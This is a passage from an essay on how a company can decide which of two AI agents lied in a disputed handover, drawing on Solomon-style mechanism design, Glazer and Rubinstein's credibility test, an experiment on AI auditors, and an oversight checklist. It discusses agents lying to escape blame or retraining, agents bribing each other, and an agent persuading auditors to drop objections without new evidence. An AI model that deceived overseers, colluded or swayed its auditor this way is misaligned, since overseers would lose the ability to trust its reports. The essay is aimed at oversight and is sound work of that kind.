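| 10% | 0.11 × R | 9 × R |
| 30% | 0.43 × R | 2.3 × R |
| 42% | 0.72 × R | 1.4 × R |
| 50% | R | R |

With a good judge, the company can choose from a wide range of penalties that deter false accusations without also deterring true ones. That range shrinks to nothing as the loss rate approaches 50%. The calculation also counts a sincerely mistaken agent as a liar.

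A safer policy would give no reward for winning and penalise an accusation only when records show it was a lie. The company could instead reward an agent for pointing to a record that settles the dispute, whichever side the record supports. A false accuser gains little from this unless it can forge the record.

### King Solomon's dilemma

Economists have studied whether the right incentives can make a liar give in without any evidence. Their usual example is the biblical story in which two women claim the same baby. Solomon proposes to cut the baby in half, and identifies the true mother as the one who would rather give it up. The trick works only if the false mother doesn't see through it. Glazer and Ma (1989), in *Efficient allocation of a "prize"*, designed a procedure that works even when both women understand it. Bag and Sabourian (2004), in *Distributing Awards Efficiently*, set out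 its steps, which for two women are:

1. The first woman says whether the baby is hers. If she says no, the second woman gets it.
2. If she says yes, the second woman either accepts this or challenges it. If she accepts, the first woman keeps the baby.
3. After a challenge, both pay a small fee. The first woman then makes a bid and pays it, and the second does the same. The higher bid wins the baby, and a tie goes to the challenger.

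Suppose the baby is worth 100 to the true mother and 60 to the false one, and the fee is 1. If the true mother goes first, she claims the baby. The false mother could challenge, but the true mother would then bid 60, and the false mother would gain nothing by matching that bid. She would lose the fee by challenging, so she accepts the claim.

If the false mother goes first, she knows that the true mother would challenge her claim. To win the bidding, she would have to pay more than 100 for something worth 60 to her. Claiming would only lose her the fee, so she gives up at once. In both cases the true mother gets the baby and nobody pays anything.

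The procedure assumes that each woman knows what the baby is worth to the other and can work out what the other will do. Later designs need less shared knowledge. *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* (Perry and Reny) requires only that the person who values the prize most knows that she does, and that everyone knows she knows. *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma* (Mihara, 2011) uses a sealed-bid auction with a small entry fee, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The false mother expects to lose, so she stays out and the auction never takes place.

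Bag and Sabourian found that Glazer and Ma's version for three or more claimants can give the prize to the wrong one. Mihara showed that bidders can profit by bribing each other under another design, in which the organiser may have to pay them. Such bribery would be a concern with two agents that can exchange messages.

All these designs depend on the rightful claimant valuing the prize most, which is plausible for a mother but not for an agent trying to avoid blame. Suppose a favourable verdict is worth 60 to an honest Builder and 100 to a lying Deployer, which the company would retrain if the lie were proven. The same three steps would then clear Deployer. If both agents valued the verdict equally, as two agents running on the same model might, Bag and Sabourian's corrected version would favour whichever agent came last in the order. The agents also have no money of their own to bid.

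In *Magical Implementation*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2024) look for a way to decide without assuming that one party values the prize more than the other. In their opening example, two exam supervisors overhear one student whisper to another. One supervisor dislikes the student who received the message and says it was "α = 3", the answer to an exam question. The other likes that student and says it was "Solve the equation α + 1 = 4 first". Neither supervisor has seen the exam questions, which do include that equation.

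The second supervisor, who says the message was the equation, is more believable. If it was the equation, the first supervisor could have solved it and reported the answer. If it was only "α = 3", the second could hardly have guessed which of many possible equations was in the exam. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore believe the party whose account, if true, explains how the other could have produced a false one, provided the other's account doesn't do the same in return. If this test doesn't favor either account, neither party gets the prize.

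The test gives no answer in the handover case, because a liar could either shorten "test run only" to "run" or expand "run" to "test run only". But suppose Deployer says the message was "run, ticket 4471", and the company finds that number only in Builder's private notes. Builder could easily have left the number out of a false account, while Deployer could hardly have invented it. Unless Deployer could have seen the notes, its account is probably true. The company shouldn't tell the agents about this test, because parties who understand the method may be able to outwit it, as Glazer and Rubinstein point out.

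### A judge independent of both agents

A judge who starts out impartial may still adopt one side's view. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test of this with 150 borderline cases about purchases, system access and disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI agent had made a decision with slightly less evidence than the rules required. An AI auditor gave a private first verdict, the agent could usually explain itself, and the auditor then gave a final verdict.

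In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected and then approved the decision, sometimes with caveats, even though the agent had supplied no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence reduced this to 4%. In the 25 cases where the agent couldn't reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. Most of the auditors had noticed the missing evidence, but the agent persuaded some of them to treat it as a caveat instead of an objection.

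In the test, no opposing agent answered the explanation, so a dispute between two agents may be less one-sided. The rule that Strange Loop Canon suggests would still suit such a dispute. Once the judge objects that a claim lacks support, the objection stands until someone supplies the evidence or the judge explains why the claim no longer matters. Strange Loop Canon acknowledges that this is strict, since a better analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. The company could allow for that by asking the judge to write down which fact it had misread.

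The judge's independence also depends on who chooses it and what it sees. Strange Loop Canon cites a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which environmental auditors reported less reliably when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. Neither agent should therefore select the judge, write the summary it reads or be able to message it privately. The judge should not have worked with either of them. It should preferably run on a different model, because a judge on the agents' own model may find the same invented details plausible.

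People at the company can have a stake in the verdict too. The engineer who gave Deployer permission to delete tables would probably prefer that Builder be at fault. Someone else should choose the evidence and judge how bad each possible mistake would be, since that determines the threshold for a verdict.

### A checklist for the overseer

1. Suspend both agents, remove their write access, and copy the records to a place neither can reach.
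2. Write down the exact claim in dispute and every explanation worth testing, including that both agents are wrong or that neither is lying.
3. Set the costs and the threshold for acting, and appoint a judge with no ties to either agent.
4. Choose starting odds from the agents' history in these roles. Don't adjust them because the agents accused each other.
5. Look for copies of the disputed message or action that neither agent could have altered. If they settle the matter, go to step 10.
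6. Rerun whatever can be rerun, and keep the question of who caused the loss separate from the question of who is lying.
7. Question saved copies of both agents separately with the same questions, then put each accusation to the agent it concerns.
8. If the matter is still open, hold a debate before a judge who hasn't seen the records from step 5. Repeat it with a fresh judge and the speaking order reversed, and ignore the verdicts if they differ.
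9. Multiply the likelihood ratios of evidence that is independent, and count overlapping evidence only once.
10. Compare the expected costs of acting against one agent, leaving both at work and suspending both, then choose the lowest.

If the company gives no verdict, it should keep a record that lets someone reopen the case later:

- **The dispute:** the exact claim, and each agent's account in its own words.
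- **The evidence:** what the company examined, who could have altered it, and the likelihood ratio given to each item.
- **The result:** the final probability of each explanation and the threshold that none of them reached.
- **The missing record:** what would have settled the case, why the company doesn't have it, and whether anyone else might.
- **The measures taken:** any suspension or loss of permissions, with an end date and a statement that it is not a finding of fault.
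- **The change for next time:** for example, that the messaging service now keeps a copy of every handover message.

The record should name both agents, because a pattern may appear later. If Deployer has unresolved disputes with four different partners, together they may be evidence against it, even though no single dispute is. The company would first have to check how often other agents in the same role end up in disputes, since an agent that runs scripts written by others will probably be blamed more often than most.
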